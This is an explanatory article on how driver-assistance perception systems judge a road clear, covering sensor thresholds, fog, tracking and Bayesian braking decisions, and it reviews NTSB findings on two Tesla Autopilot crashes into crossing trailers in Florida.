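# How driving systems judge a road clear and why they miss slow trucks and other rare obstacles

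## How cameras and radar produce evidence of an obstacle

Driver-assistance and automated-driving systems decide many times a second whether the road ahead is empty. No sensor measures this directly, so software builds a list of objects from the camera's array of brightness values and the radar's faint, noisy echoes. The system treats the road as clear when nothing on that list is in the car's path. It can fail to report a real obstacle, which is called a miss or false negative, or report an obstacle that isn't there, which is called a false alarm or false positive. Most design choices in this process reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

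Several systems act on the list. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver when it judges a collision imminent. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead. Partial automation, which the engineering body SAE International classes as Level 2, steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, describes a Ford with all three systems. The car had one forward camera at the top of the windscreen and five radars behind the bumpers.

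Suppose such a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) and a truck is stopped in its lane 150 metres ahead. Without braking, the car would reach the truck in five seconds. Stopping takes about 56 metres of hard braking, so the system has roughly three seconds to turn raw signals into a decision.

### From pixels to a list of objects

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a collection of simulated driving scenes, uses a wide-angle camera with an image 1,280 pixels across. A truck 2.5 metres wide at 150 metres would cover about nine pixels of that width. The camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer it, for instance from the truck's apparent size or the point where its wheels meet the road.

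A neural network, a program whose weights come from training on labelled images, recognises objects in the image. At each of thousands of positions, it predicts a box that might enclose an object, with a score between 0 and 1 for each class, such as "car" or "truck". The software then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, and where several boxes overlap on one object, it keeps the highest-scoring one.

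Say the best box around the truck scores 0.22 and the threshold stands at 0.25. The box vanishes inside the detector. The planner, the part of the software that chooses speed and path, receives the same list it would receive on an empty road, with no trace that something came close to qualifying. A score of 0.22 and a score of 0.001 have the same effect on the car, which is none. (The score looks like a probability, but nothing guarantees that it behaves like one.)

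Nearly all of the thousands of boxes in each frame cover tarmac, sky, shadows and hoardings. Without the threshold, the planner would receive a constant stream of false vehicle detections.

### From echoes to points

A car radar sends out chirps, short radio pulses of steadily rising frequency, usually around 77 GHz. By the time an echo returns from a truck, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the truck's range. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives this difference as 2*SR*/*c*, where *S* is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises, *R* is the range and *c* is the speed of light. If the chirp rises by 10 MHz every microsecond, a truck 150 metres away produces a difference of 10 MHz.

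The radar measures speed using the Doppler effect. If the distance to the truck changes between chirps, the phase of the echo shifts, and the rate of that shift, multiplied by half the wavelength, gives the speed along the line of sight. The radar finds direction by comparing the echo's phase across several antennas. The result is a three-dimensional block of cells, each holding the echo power for one combination of range, angle and speed.

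Most radar cells contain only noise, so radar also needs a threshold, and a fixed one would work poorly because the background varies. The usual method, called constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection, estimates the background around each cell from its neighbours and keeps the cell only if its power exceeds that level by a set factor. In one frame that Fang and colleagues show, CFAR reduced 12.5 million cells to 262 points, of which 157 belonged to stationary objects. This step discards weak echoes, just as the camera's detector discards low-scoring boxes.

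Some of the radar echoes that remain do not come from obstacles. Echoes from bridges, signs, the road surface and other things that are not obstacles are called clutter. Strong reflectors can also create false points. In *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024), a van produced a ring of them around itself because its echo leaked into neighbouring angles. Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2021), in *The Radar Ghost Dataset*, identify another major source of false positives, "ghost" objects that appear when a signal bounces off a second surface on its way back. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, note that a radar may fail to register a truck's low trailer. The measured point can then jump forward from the vehicle's rear to its cab, which makes the gap look longer than it is.

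### Why a stopped truck resembles a bridge

Radar measures an object's speed relative to the car, so fixed objects ahead of a moving car register as approaching. A fixed object at an angle *θ* from the direction of travel approaches at *v* cos *θ*, where *v* is the car's speed. One directly ahead therefore approaches at the car's full speed, 30 metres per second.

When a car travelling at 30 metres per second follows a truck travelling at 20, it closes on the truck at 10 metres per second. It closes on stationary objects in the same direction at 30, so speed distinguishes the truck from a sign gantry even at the same range. If the truck stops, the car closes on both at 30, and speed no longer distinguishes them.

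Height could distinguish a bridge from an obstacle on the road, but most car radars measure it poorly. Scholtes and Eckstein explain that radar beams cover only a narrow vertical angle, which makes it hard to tell whether a car can pass beneath an object. From 150 metres, the underside of a bridge five metres above the road is less than two degrees above a radar at bumper height. At 50 metres the angle is about five degrees, but by then the car in the example can no longer stop in time.

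According to Scholtes and Eckstein, radar detects stationary objects well, contrary to common belief, but the software often neglects the detections. It does so especially when the object has never been seen to move, because overhead structures would otherwise set off the brakes. Ford's cruise control applies a rule of this kind above 65 mph. Drives recorded by comma.ai, a company that sells add-on driver assistance, give some support to the worry about needless braking. Overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic braking events in which the driver had not stepped in, and a plastic container and a metal plate caused two needless brakings as well. The sample is small, but a car that brakes hard for a bridge on a motorway endangers whoever is behind it.

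A slow truck is easier for radar to detect than a stopped one, but its closing speed can still match that of roadside scenery. If the car travels at speed *v* and the truck ahead at speed *u*, the gap closes at *v* − *u*. A fixed object gives the same reading at an angle *θ* from the direction of travel, where cos *θ* = 1 − *u*/*v*. For a truck at 5 metres per second that angle is 34 degrees, where there are often barriers and buildings. A radar with perfect angular resolution could easily separate them from the truck, but car antennas are small, and strong roadside echoes spill into other directions while keeping their speed reading. To isolate moving objects, Fang and colleagues therefore suppressed the whole band of speeds that scenery can produce, in every direction. They acknowledge that this also removes some road users ahead, mainly those travelling much slower than the car.

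How slow a truck must be before a radar filter confuses it with scenery depends on the filter's design. If a radar covers 60 degrees to each side, the closing speeds it measures for stationary scenery range from half the car's speed to its full speed. A filter that treats everything in that range as scenery would include a truck ahead moving at less than half the car's speed, here 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A filter that compares each point only with the scenery expected in its own direction would confuse the two only when the truck's speed is within the measurement error.

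Doppler measures only motion along the line of sight, so a truck crossing the road at right angles straight ahead gives the same speed reading as a wall. The radar has to detect the truck's sideways movement as a change of angle, which takes time. *RadarOSV* (2026), which lists slow objects among its failure cases, gives the example of an object crossing at 2 metres per second. It moves 0.4 metres in a fifth of a second, but one angular cell at a range of 30 metres is 0.7 metres wide, so it can stay within the same cell. A radar also measures only a limited span of speeds, and readings outside that span wrap round to the other end. When Fang and colleagues' car was travelling at 28 metres per second, the scenery straight ahead appeared to recede at 18 metres per second.

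### Fog, glare, darkness and dust

Fog replaces light from a truck with light scattered by droplets, and the share of the truck's light that reaches the camera shrinks exponentially with distance. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. When visibility is 100 metres, a truck at 150 metres keeps about 1% of its contrast.

Panwar and colleagues rendered the same simulated scenes in clear air and at three densities of fog, then ran a standard detector on them. In their results, recall is the share of labelled vehicles that the detector found, which is in effect its average detection probability for those vehicles. Precision is the share of its detections that were correct.

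| Visibility | Recall, trained on clear images | Precision, trained on clear images | Recall, trained on fog of that density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.62 | 0.81 | – |
| About 165 m | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| About 100 m | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| About 50 m | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

As the fog thickens, precision falls much less than recall. The detector mainly misses more vehicles and, to a lesser degree, reports wrong ones, so its output increasingly resembles that for an empty road. The last column suggests that much of the loss comes from unfamiliar images and that training can recover it. It is uncertain how far these results apply to real roads, because the fog was artificial, the labels stopped at 100 metres, and simulated fog also hides background detail that would otherwise distract the detector. Software that removes fog from the image before detection recovered only a third to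 a half of the lost accuracy.

Some cars also carry lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a precise three-dimensional set of points. Fog degrades it badly because the light has to cross the fog twice and the droplets send back reflections of their own. In the densest simulated fog, lidar returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured the effect with real hardware, using a fog machine and cars parked 10 to 20 metres away. A typical lidar keeps only the two or three strongest reflections along each ray. In the thinnest fog, the car was among the three strongest for 87.1% of the rays aimed at it. In the thickest, it was among the three strongest for 34.9% and the single strongest for just 11.6%. The raw data often still contained the car's reflection, but the selection step discarded it.

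Fog barely weakens radar signals. Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, and fog droplets, at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across, are too small to scatter much of the signal. Studies agree that fog affects lidar more than radar. The review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) reports that fog and smoke degrade lidar the most. In *RADE-Net* (2026), detectors that use lidar perform best in normal weather but much worse in fog, sleet and snow, while the performance of radar-based detectors changes much less. Studies agree less about rain. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives a loss of about 10 decibels per kilometre for radar in heavy rain, compared with about 35 for a common type of lidar at similarly poor visibility. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*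 (2024) reports that rain degrades radar slightly more than lidar in relative terms.

Glare and darkness mainly affect cameras. Very bright light can saturate the image, as *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) describes, and saturated pixels give a detector no contrast to use. In the dark, a camera depends on headlights and on the other vehicle's lamps. The owner's manual of the Ford that the NTSB examined warns that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night. Radar and lidar supply their own illumination, so they work by day and night. Dust has effects similar to those of fog. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) cites recordings in which lidar detected the airborne particles and lost the obstacles behind them, but Scholtes and Eckstein found that dust had little or no effect on radar.

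The camera could distinguish a stopped truck from a bridge, but it works less well in fog, glare and darkness. The radar keeps working in those conditions and picks up a strong stationary echo from the truck, but it can't determine the echo's height.

### Tracks and fusion

A single detection rarely triggers a response. Software groups the points that seem to belong to the same object and maintains a track, which is a record of that object across measurements. At each step it predicts where the object should be next, looks for a new detection nearby, and updates the track if it finds one. Designers commonly require several matches before they treat a track as real, which removes many false detections that appear only briefly but delays the response. At 20 measurements a second, five matches take a quarter of a second, in which the car travels 7.5 metres at the example speed of 30 metres per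 second.

Tracks also record an object's past movement, which can determine whether the system treats a stationary vehicle as an obstacle. If the radar followed a truck as it slowed to a halt, the track shows that the truck was moving, which distinguishes it from a bridge. The radar has no such record of a truck that broke down before the car came within range, or of a stopped truck that was hidden by a vehicle ahead until that vehicle changed lanes.

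Sensor fusion combines the evidence of several sensors into one estimate. The simplest rules work on finished detections. If braking requires the camera and the radar to agree, the car ignores a radar echo from a bridge as long as the camera reports nothing there, but it also fails to brake for a truck that the camera misses in fog, however strong the truck's echo. If either sensor is enough, the car brakes for the truck but also for the bridge. A designer can choose different rules for different actions, since a needless chime does much less harm than a needless emergency stop. According to the NTSB, the Ford's AEB acted on fused camera and radar data and needed a high level of confidence, while its collision warning could sound for a moving object on radar evidence alone.

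Newer designs merge the signals earlier. A neural network receives partly processed data from every sensor and scores the combination, so a faint image and a firm echo can be weighed together before a threshold removes either. The gains so far vary. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a camera and lidar system, average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) rose from 0.655 to 0.663 in dense fog, a smaller gain than in moderate fog. Their simulated radar covered less than half of the labelled vehicles and gave no echo strength, which probably limited the improvement. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a lidar and camera system fell to 0.33 in fog, and a system with radar in place of the lidar reached 0.65 in sparse fog. The two figures may not cover the same density of fog, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

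### Free, occupied and not observed

An object list records things. An occupancy grid records places: it divides the road into small cells and stores for each one a probability *p* that something occupies it. Software usually stores this as log-odds, *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because an update then becomes an addition:

*L*(new) = *L*(old) + ln(*P*(measurement if occupied) / *P*(measurement if empty))

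The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the measurement is with an obstacle in the cell than without one. The rule is Bayes' rule in another form.

A cell that starts at *p* = 0.5 has *L* = 0. If a radar point falls in it, and such points are four times as likely when the cell is occupied, *L* rises by ln 4, about 1.39, and *p* becomes 0.8. A second point brings *L* to 2.77 and *p* to 0.94. If three laser rays then pass through the cell and reflect off something further away, each four times as likely when the cell is empty, *L* drops to −1.39 and *p* to 0.2.

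When fog blinds the lidar, a missing return is about as likely with a truck in the cell as without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 and its logarithm about 0, so the cell's occupancy estimate should not change. *Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) recommends this treatment for exploring robots. Only a valid ray that passes through a location should count as evidence that the location is empty, and a dropped or saturated return should not. The paper also recommends requiring more evidence to clear an obstacle from the map for collision checking than to revise a guess about where to look next.

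A cell with *p* = 0.5 may never have been measured, or it may have plenty of conflicting evidence. *ERA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each cell in an indoor robot's map a separate "observed" flag, which distinguishes free cells from unknown ones. Other maps have only two states, including the one *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) describes for walking robots. In that map, confidence that a cell is occupied decays whenever detections stop arriving, and the cell counts as free once confidence falls below a lower threshold. This is sensible at short range in clear air, since it lets the map remove a ball that has rolled away. On a foggy motorway, the same rule would mark an occupied cell as free if fog stopped the sensor from detecting the obstacle.

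Keeping every recorded obstacle in the grid can block clear routes. Huang and colleagues tested an existing robot navigation system that never erased an obstacle from its map. With a depth sensor, it found its target in 68.2% of trials. When they replaced the sensor with distances estimated from camera images, false obstacles accumulated and closed passages, and success fell to 10.8%. Success recovered to 61.7% once later views of free space could clear old entries and the robot kept moving to obtain such views. Huang and colleagues also limited how much evidence a cell could accumulate. The addition rule assumes that every measurement is independent, but successive images from nearly the same spot tend to repeat the same error.

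A plain object list has no entry for road that the sensors failed to measure. According to the NTSB, the Ford's cruise control accelerates to its set speed when the path ahead is clear. A control of this kind treats an unmeasured lane as empty unless separate software detects that a sensor has lost its view.

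## A worked calculation of a stopped truck in fog

Software that estimates the probability that the road ahead is clear can represent uncertainty that an object list discards, but its answer depends on the numbers engineers give it. The following example and its figures are invented. A car is driving through fog on a motorway at 30 metres per second, and its software assesses the road in 150-metre stretches. One stretch in 10,000 has a truck stopped in the car's lane. The radar picks up a stationary echo from the stretch ahead, the camera detects nothing, and the software has to decide whether to brake.

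### The base rate and the radar echo

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the base rate, or prior probability: how often the hazard occurs before the software considers any sensor evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a truck, *T*, in the light of some evidence, *E*:

*P*(*T* given *E*) = *P*(*E* given *T*) × *P*(*T*) / *P*(*E*)

Here *P*(*E*) is the overall probability of the evidence, with or without a truck. The rule is easier to apply with odds, which are the probability that there is a truck divided by the probability that there isn't:

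odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The addition rule for occupancy grids is the logarithm of this equation.

Suppose the radar picks up a stationary echo on 90% of stretches with a stopped truck and on 1% of stretches without one, where the echo comes from a bridge or sign. The echo is 90 times as likely with a truck as without, a likelihood ratio of 90. It therefore raises the odds of a truck from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

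Counting gives the same result. Of a million stretches, 100 contain a stopped truck, and 90 of those return an echo. Of the other 999,900 stretches, 9,999 also return an echo. Only 90 of the 10,089 echoes come from trucks. A likelihood ratio of 90 would make a truck nearly certain only if about half of all stretches contained one.

### A camera that reports nothing

The lack of a camera detection is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of no detection if a truck is there, divided by the probability of no detection if the road is empty. The second probability is close to 1, so the ratio is roughly the camera's miss rate.

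If the camera misses half of such trucks in this fog, the odds halve and the probability falls from 0.9% to about 0.45%. If the software instead uses the camera's clear-weather miss rate of 1%, the odds fall by a factor of 100 and the probability drops to about 0.009%. That is slightly below the base rate, so the lack of a camera detection has more than cancelled a strong radar echo.

Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly and use the same figure for how rare trucks are. The fiftyfold difference comes entirely from the miss rate. In fog so thick that the camera misses every truck, the ratio would be 1 and the radar's 0.9% should not change, just as a missing lidar return should leave an occupancy grid unchanged.

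Miss rates rise in fog, though perhaps less sharply than in the example. The detector that Panwar and colleagues trained on clear images missed about twice as many vehicles in their densest simulated fog as in clear air.

Software can't easily detect a rise in its own miss rate while driving, because a missed object may leave no trace in the detector's output. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a separate monitor on a lidar detector's internal activity to flag frames in which the detector had missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead. The detector's own confidence scores did worse than guessing at this, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so have higher top scores. The monitor did better than guessing, but to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 76% of the frames without one.

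### When braking is worth its cost

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss and *p* the probability of a truck. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, since it is needless whenever there is no truck. Driving on has an expected cost of *pM*. Braking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake when the probability of a stopped truck is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should brake at 0.45% and drive on at 0.009%, so the choice of miss rate determines whether it brakes.

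This form of the rule assumes that no harm results when the system brakes for a real truck. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version for medical decisions, with a separate value for each of the four combinations of truth and action. In the truck example, braking might start too late to prevent the collision and only make it less severe. If braking removed half the harm, *M* would halve and the threshold would double to about 0.2%.

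There is a serious case against braking when the chance of a truck is 0.45%. The million stretches contain 45 trucks that return an echo but that the camera misses, and 9,999 empty stretches that give the same readings from both sensors. The car would therefore make about 220 needless stops for each real truck. With one false echo per hundred stretches, it would brake hard for nothing every 15 kilometres, or about every eight minutes. Few drivers would leave such a system switched on, and each needless stop in fog risks a collision from behind.

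The threshold formula accounts for all this if *F* includes it. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should still brake, because the 220 needless stops together are less bad than the one miss they prevent. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1% and the car should drive on, even with the correct miss rate for fog. People who disagree about whether the car should brake here may therefore disagree only about whether a miss is more or less than about 220 times as bad as a needless stop.

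A single ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm is crude, because some false alarms barely slow a car and some misses are harmless. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the two kinds of error separately. It scores a false alarm by the total speed the car loses, and a miss by the peak braking the car would then need. On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. A car can also have a lower threshold for slowing down early than for an emergency stop, because slowing down needlessly does less harm than stopping needlessly.

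In the truck example, the planner should also compare its threshold with the probability of hitting anything along the whole path. Suppose the software puts the chance of a truck at 0.45% but the truck's position is uncertain, so it spreads that probability evenly over ten places in the lane. Each place then has 0.045%, and a planner that checks them one at a time finds none above the 0.1% threshold. Greater uncertainty about where an obstacle is can therefore lead to less cautious driving. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) discusses this problem, known as probability dilution, for robots moving among pedestrians.

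### How a track fades

The same arithmetic governs a truck that the system has already begun to track. Let *r* be the probability that the tracked object exists, and *P* the detection probability, the chance that the sensor reports an object that is really there. If the next measurement contains no detection at all, then

*r*(new) = (1 − *P*)*r* / (1 − *Pr*)

The numerator is the probability that the object exists and the sensor missed it. The denominator is the total probability of no detection, which adds the case where there is no object. Each non-detection multiplies the odds that the object exists by 1 − *P*.

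Take a track that starts at *r* = 0.6:

| Assumed detection probability | After one miss | After two misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 42% |

With *P* at 0.3, the track's probability falls below 0.4% after 17 misses in a row. At 20 measurements a second, that takes 0.85 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds when *P* is 0.95. If fog has cut the true detection probability to 0.3 but the software still uses 0.95, it will delete the truck almost at once.

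Zetterqvist, Gustafsson and Hendeby (2026), in *Bernoulli Filtering for Multi-Sensor Tracking with Thresholded Measurements*, tested a fuller version of this update, in which *P* depends on the object's position and the sensor's threshold. They simulated one moving target and four directional radio receivers, only some of which could usually detect it. When the filter was set for receivers more sensitive than the simulated ones, the lack of detections from receivers facing the wrong way counted as evidence that the target was absent, and the filter sometimes lost it. With the correct threshold, a combined measure of position error, misses and false alarms was 53.9% lower than with *P* fixed at 0.9, and about 36% lower than with a filter that estimated *P* from the measurements as it ran.

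These results don't support setting *P* low as a precaution. When the filter was set for less sensitive receivers than it had, it treated real detections as clutter and so missed the target. A false track also lasts longer when *P* is low, which can make a car brake for something that was never there.

### Repeated frames are not fresh evidence

Multiplying the odds by 1 − *P* after every miss assumes that the measurements are independent, as does the addition rule for occupancy grids. Misses in fog usually aren't independent, because by the next frame the truck is only 1.5 metres closer and the fog is the same.

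In the invented example, suppose the camera detects nothing for ten frames, or half a second, and the software uses the correct single-frame miss rate of one half. If it treats the frames as independent, it halves the odds ten times and gets a probability of about 0.0009%, far below the threshold for braking. But if the fog hides the truck in all ten frames or in none, the ten frames provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability should stay at 0.45%. The software would then underestimate the probability even though its miss rate is correct.

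Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a case on a real road in which a lidar detector lost a distant car for three frames, probably because of the distance and because the car's black surfaces absorbed the laser light. If the car's probability of existing starts at 0.999 and the detector has a 0.95 chance of detecting it in each frame, three independent misses reduce that probability to 0.11. Motro and Ghosh added a second variable to each track for whether the detector can currently detect the object at all. A run of misses then also lowers the probability that the object is detectable, and in their example the car's probability of existing fell only to 0.875.

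False alarms can also persist across frames. In another of their recordings, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a vehicle for several frames. The detector's confidence was only about 0.15, but in their simplified calculation, treating four such detections as independent gives a 0.998 probability that a vehicle is there. Tracking persistent false objects as a separate class raised a standard tracking score by 5 to 14 points out of 100, depending on the detector. The variable for persistent misses added at most 1.3 points, although fog would probably change how the two corrections compare.

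An average score can also hide a rare but dangerous run of misses. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated the risk that a car with lidar, driving in a city at up to 40 km/h, would hit a stopped car because of missed detections. Outside crowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of test frames. The tracker dropped a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and five more missed frames could then lead to a crash. A crash therefore needed at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of that would be at most about 1 in 87,000, even with the miss rate raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error.

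Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, all the misses would come from cars that the detector never recognised. With the same 5.2% miss rate per frame, it would then miss about one stopped car in 19 throughout the approach.

Other experiments point to persistent errors. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) made objects disappear at random from the list that a simulated car's planner received. They varied the average detection rate and how long objects stayed missing separately, and the second affected collisions much more. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it flagged current ones, and they suggest this may be partly because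 errors persist.

Multiplying radar and camera evidence together requires a similar assumption, that the two sensors' errors are independent given whether a truck is present. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested this for neural networks on simple image-recognition tasks. Even networks with different designs and separate training data made errors with a correlation of about 0.6. If two detectors each miss 10% of trucks, independence implies that both miss the same truck 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 6.4%. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but did not remove it. Fog barely affects radar, so the assumption is safer in the truck example than it would be for two cameras.

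### Correcting for the training data

The calculation so far has used likelihood ratios, but a neural network usually outputs something like a posterior probability, which reflects how common trucks were in its training data. Developers often make a rare hazard far more common in the training data than it is on the road, so that the network can learn to recognise it.

Suppose half the training examples contained a stopped truck. For evidence with a likelihood ratio of 90, a well-trained network would then output 90/91, or 98.9%. The correction replaces the training odds with those of the road:

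corrected odds = output odds × (odds of a truck on the road / odds of a truck in training)

The training odds are 1, so the corrected odds are 90 to 9,999 and the probability is again 0.9%. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, is the standard reference for this method. *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (2023) applies a similar correction when the new base rates are unknown, estimating them from how often the classifier chooses each class in use. That estimate relies on knowing how often the classifier mistakes one class for another, and fog would change those error rates.

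Flores and colleagues explain that the correction also assumes that trucks look the same on the road as in training and differ only in how common they are. This assumption fails in fog. A network trained on clear images needs a new likelihood ratio for fog, and adjusting the base rate won't provide one.

The network's output must also be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in a hundred of the events given a 1% probability should happen. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) points out that modern neural networks aren't calibrated without further adjustment.

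A network's probabilities can be calibrated for the most likely class but not for the others, a distinction that *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) makes in its definitions. If a network gives 97% to "bridge" and 0.5% to "truck", a calibration check on the top class tests only the 97%, even though the braking decision depends on the 0.5%.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a system useful. Software that gave every stretch of road a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated in the example, but it would never brake. Flores and colleagues make the same point about a weather forecast that always gives the long-run average. They also show that a single decision needs calibration only around its threshold. For braking, the software must correctly sort cases into those above and below 0.1%, but it matters little whether a stated 60% is really 80%.

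### Counting rarity twice

If trucks were as rare in the training data as they are on the road, the network's 0.9% already includes the base rate. An engineer who then applied the correction for a half-and-half training set would count the rarity of trucks twice. Before adding the camera's evidence, the result would be about 1 in 1.1 million, roughly a thousandth of the braking threshold.

Sensor fusion can introduce the same error. If the radar software and the camera software each output a probability that includes the base rate, multiplying their odds counts the base rate twice, so the fusion software has to divide it out once.

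The threshold for braking should depend only on how much harm needless braking and a missed truck would each cause. Raising it because stopped trucks are rare would count their rarity twice, since Bayes' rule already accounts for it, which is why a likelihood ratio of 90 gives a probability of only 0.9%.

Some developers instead set the weight given to a miss through the training data, by changing the proportion of examples without the hazard. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how large that change should be, but argues that it has little effect on the classifiers some standard learning methods produce. Its advice would put the weight in the decision rule, where engineers can see and change it.

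### Why a low base rate leaves little margin

Using a low base rate is correct in itself. If the software assumed that half of all stretches had a stopped truck, it would still calculate about a 5% probability of a truck on a stretch with no radar echo and no camera detection. That is about fifty times the threshold, so the car would brake on empty road everywhere. With the true base rate, the probability is about 0.0005%.

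The danger comes from separate errors: using a clear-weather miss rate in fog, treating repeated frames as independent, counting rarity twice, and setting a threshold that gives too little weight to the harm of a miss. When stopped trucks are rare, these errors are more likely to change what the car does. If one stretch in ten had a stopped truck, the clear-weather miss rate would still leave a probability of about 9%, and the car would brake despite the mistake. A rate of 1 in 1,000 might be closer to the truth in fog, if crashes ahead leave vehicles standing in the lane. At that rate, the same mistake gives 0.09%, and the car drives on.

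## Slow and crossing trucks struck by cars on driver assistance, 2016 to 2024

Between 2016 and 2024, cars using driver assistance hit several trucks at high speed. In the two best-documented crashes, both in Florida, the car hit the side of a trailer as the truck crossed the road. Fog played no part in either. In two crashes in China, the car hit a service truck from behind, but much less public information is available about these.

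### Delray Beach, March 2019

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was heading south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach at 69 mph (31 metres per second), 14 mph above the limit. A truck left a farm driveway to the car's right, slowed at the stop sign without fully stopping, and crossed the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and went underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver, and the car coasted another 510 metres.

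The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reconstructs the crash from the car's logs, its forward camera and a security camera at the farm. The weather was clear and the road dry. The approaching dawn gave a little light, but the junction had no street lamps. The trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge, and its amber side lights worked when investigators inspected them later.

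The driver switched on adaptive cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact, about 380 metres from the junction, with the speed set to 69 mph. Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, followed 2.4 seconds later. The two functions together make up Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at that speed it gave the first warning only after about 25 seconds without hands detected. About four seconds before the impact, another car passed in front of the truck, which then began to cross. The Tesla gave no collision warning, and neither the driver nor the software braked or steered away.

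Cruise control checked the road ahead only for a vehicle in the car's lane. It detected none, so it held 69 mph until the car hit the trailer.

If the truck kept to a steady 11 mph, its front reached the car's path about 2.6 seconds before the impact. To stop short of the trailer, the car needed about 60 metres of hard braking, starting about 1.9 seconds before the impact. Software that reacted only once the truck was in the path therefore had about 0.7 seconds to decide to brake. Even one second of braking would have cut the impact speed to about 51 mph. A driver could have started braking earlier by watching the truck approach the stop sign, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

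### Tesla's account of the failure

Tesla told the NTSB that it had designed the car's AEB for front-to-rear collisions, and that neither AEB nor the collision warning was designed to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. AEB braked only if the radar and camera agreed, and the software could be slow to classify a vehicle with a complex or unusual shape as a threat, or fail to do so.

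The company also said that the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as it crossed, and that no camera detection ever matched a radar detection. "Not consistently" suggests that the camera software found the truck some of the time and then lost it. Under a rule that requires camera and radar to agree, an intermittent camera detection has no effect unless the radar software detects an object in the same place at the same moment.

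The NTSB's account leaves the radar's part unclear. The radar may have received no usable echo, or its software may have discarded the echo as clutter. The software may instead have kept the echo but placed it where the camera software had detected nothing. All three faults would produce the same mismatch but would need different repairs.

The trailer can't have been too small to detect. It was 16 metres long, and from 60 metres away it spanned about 15 degrees of the view ahead, roughly six times as much as the back of a truck would. Its motion was less useful to the radar, because a truck crossing at right angles gives much the same speed reading as a wall.

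### Williston, May 2016

Nearly three years earlier, on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S had hit a trailer in much the same way near Williston, also in Florida. The truck, coming from the opposite direction, had turned left across the car's lanes. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, and the car's driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calculates that the driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond after reaching the top of a slight rise.

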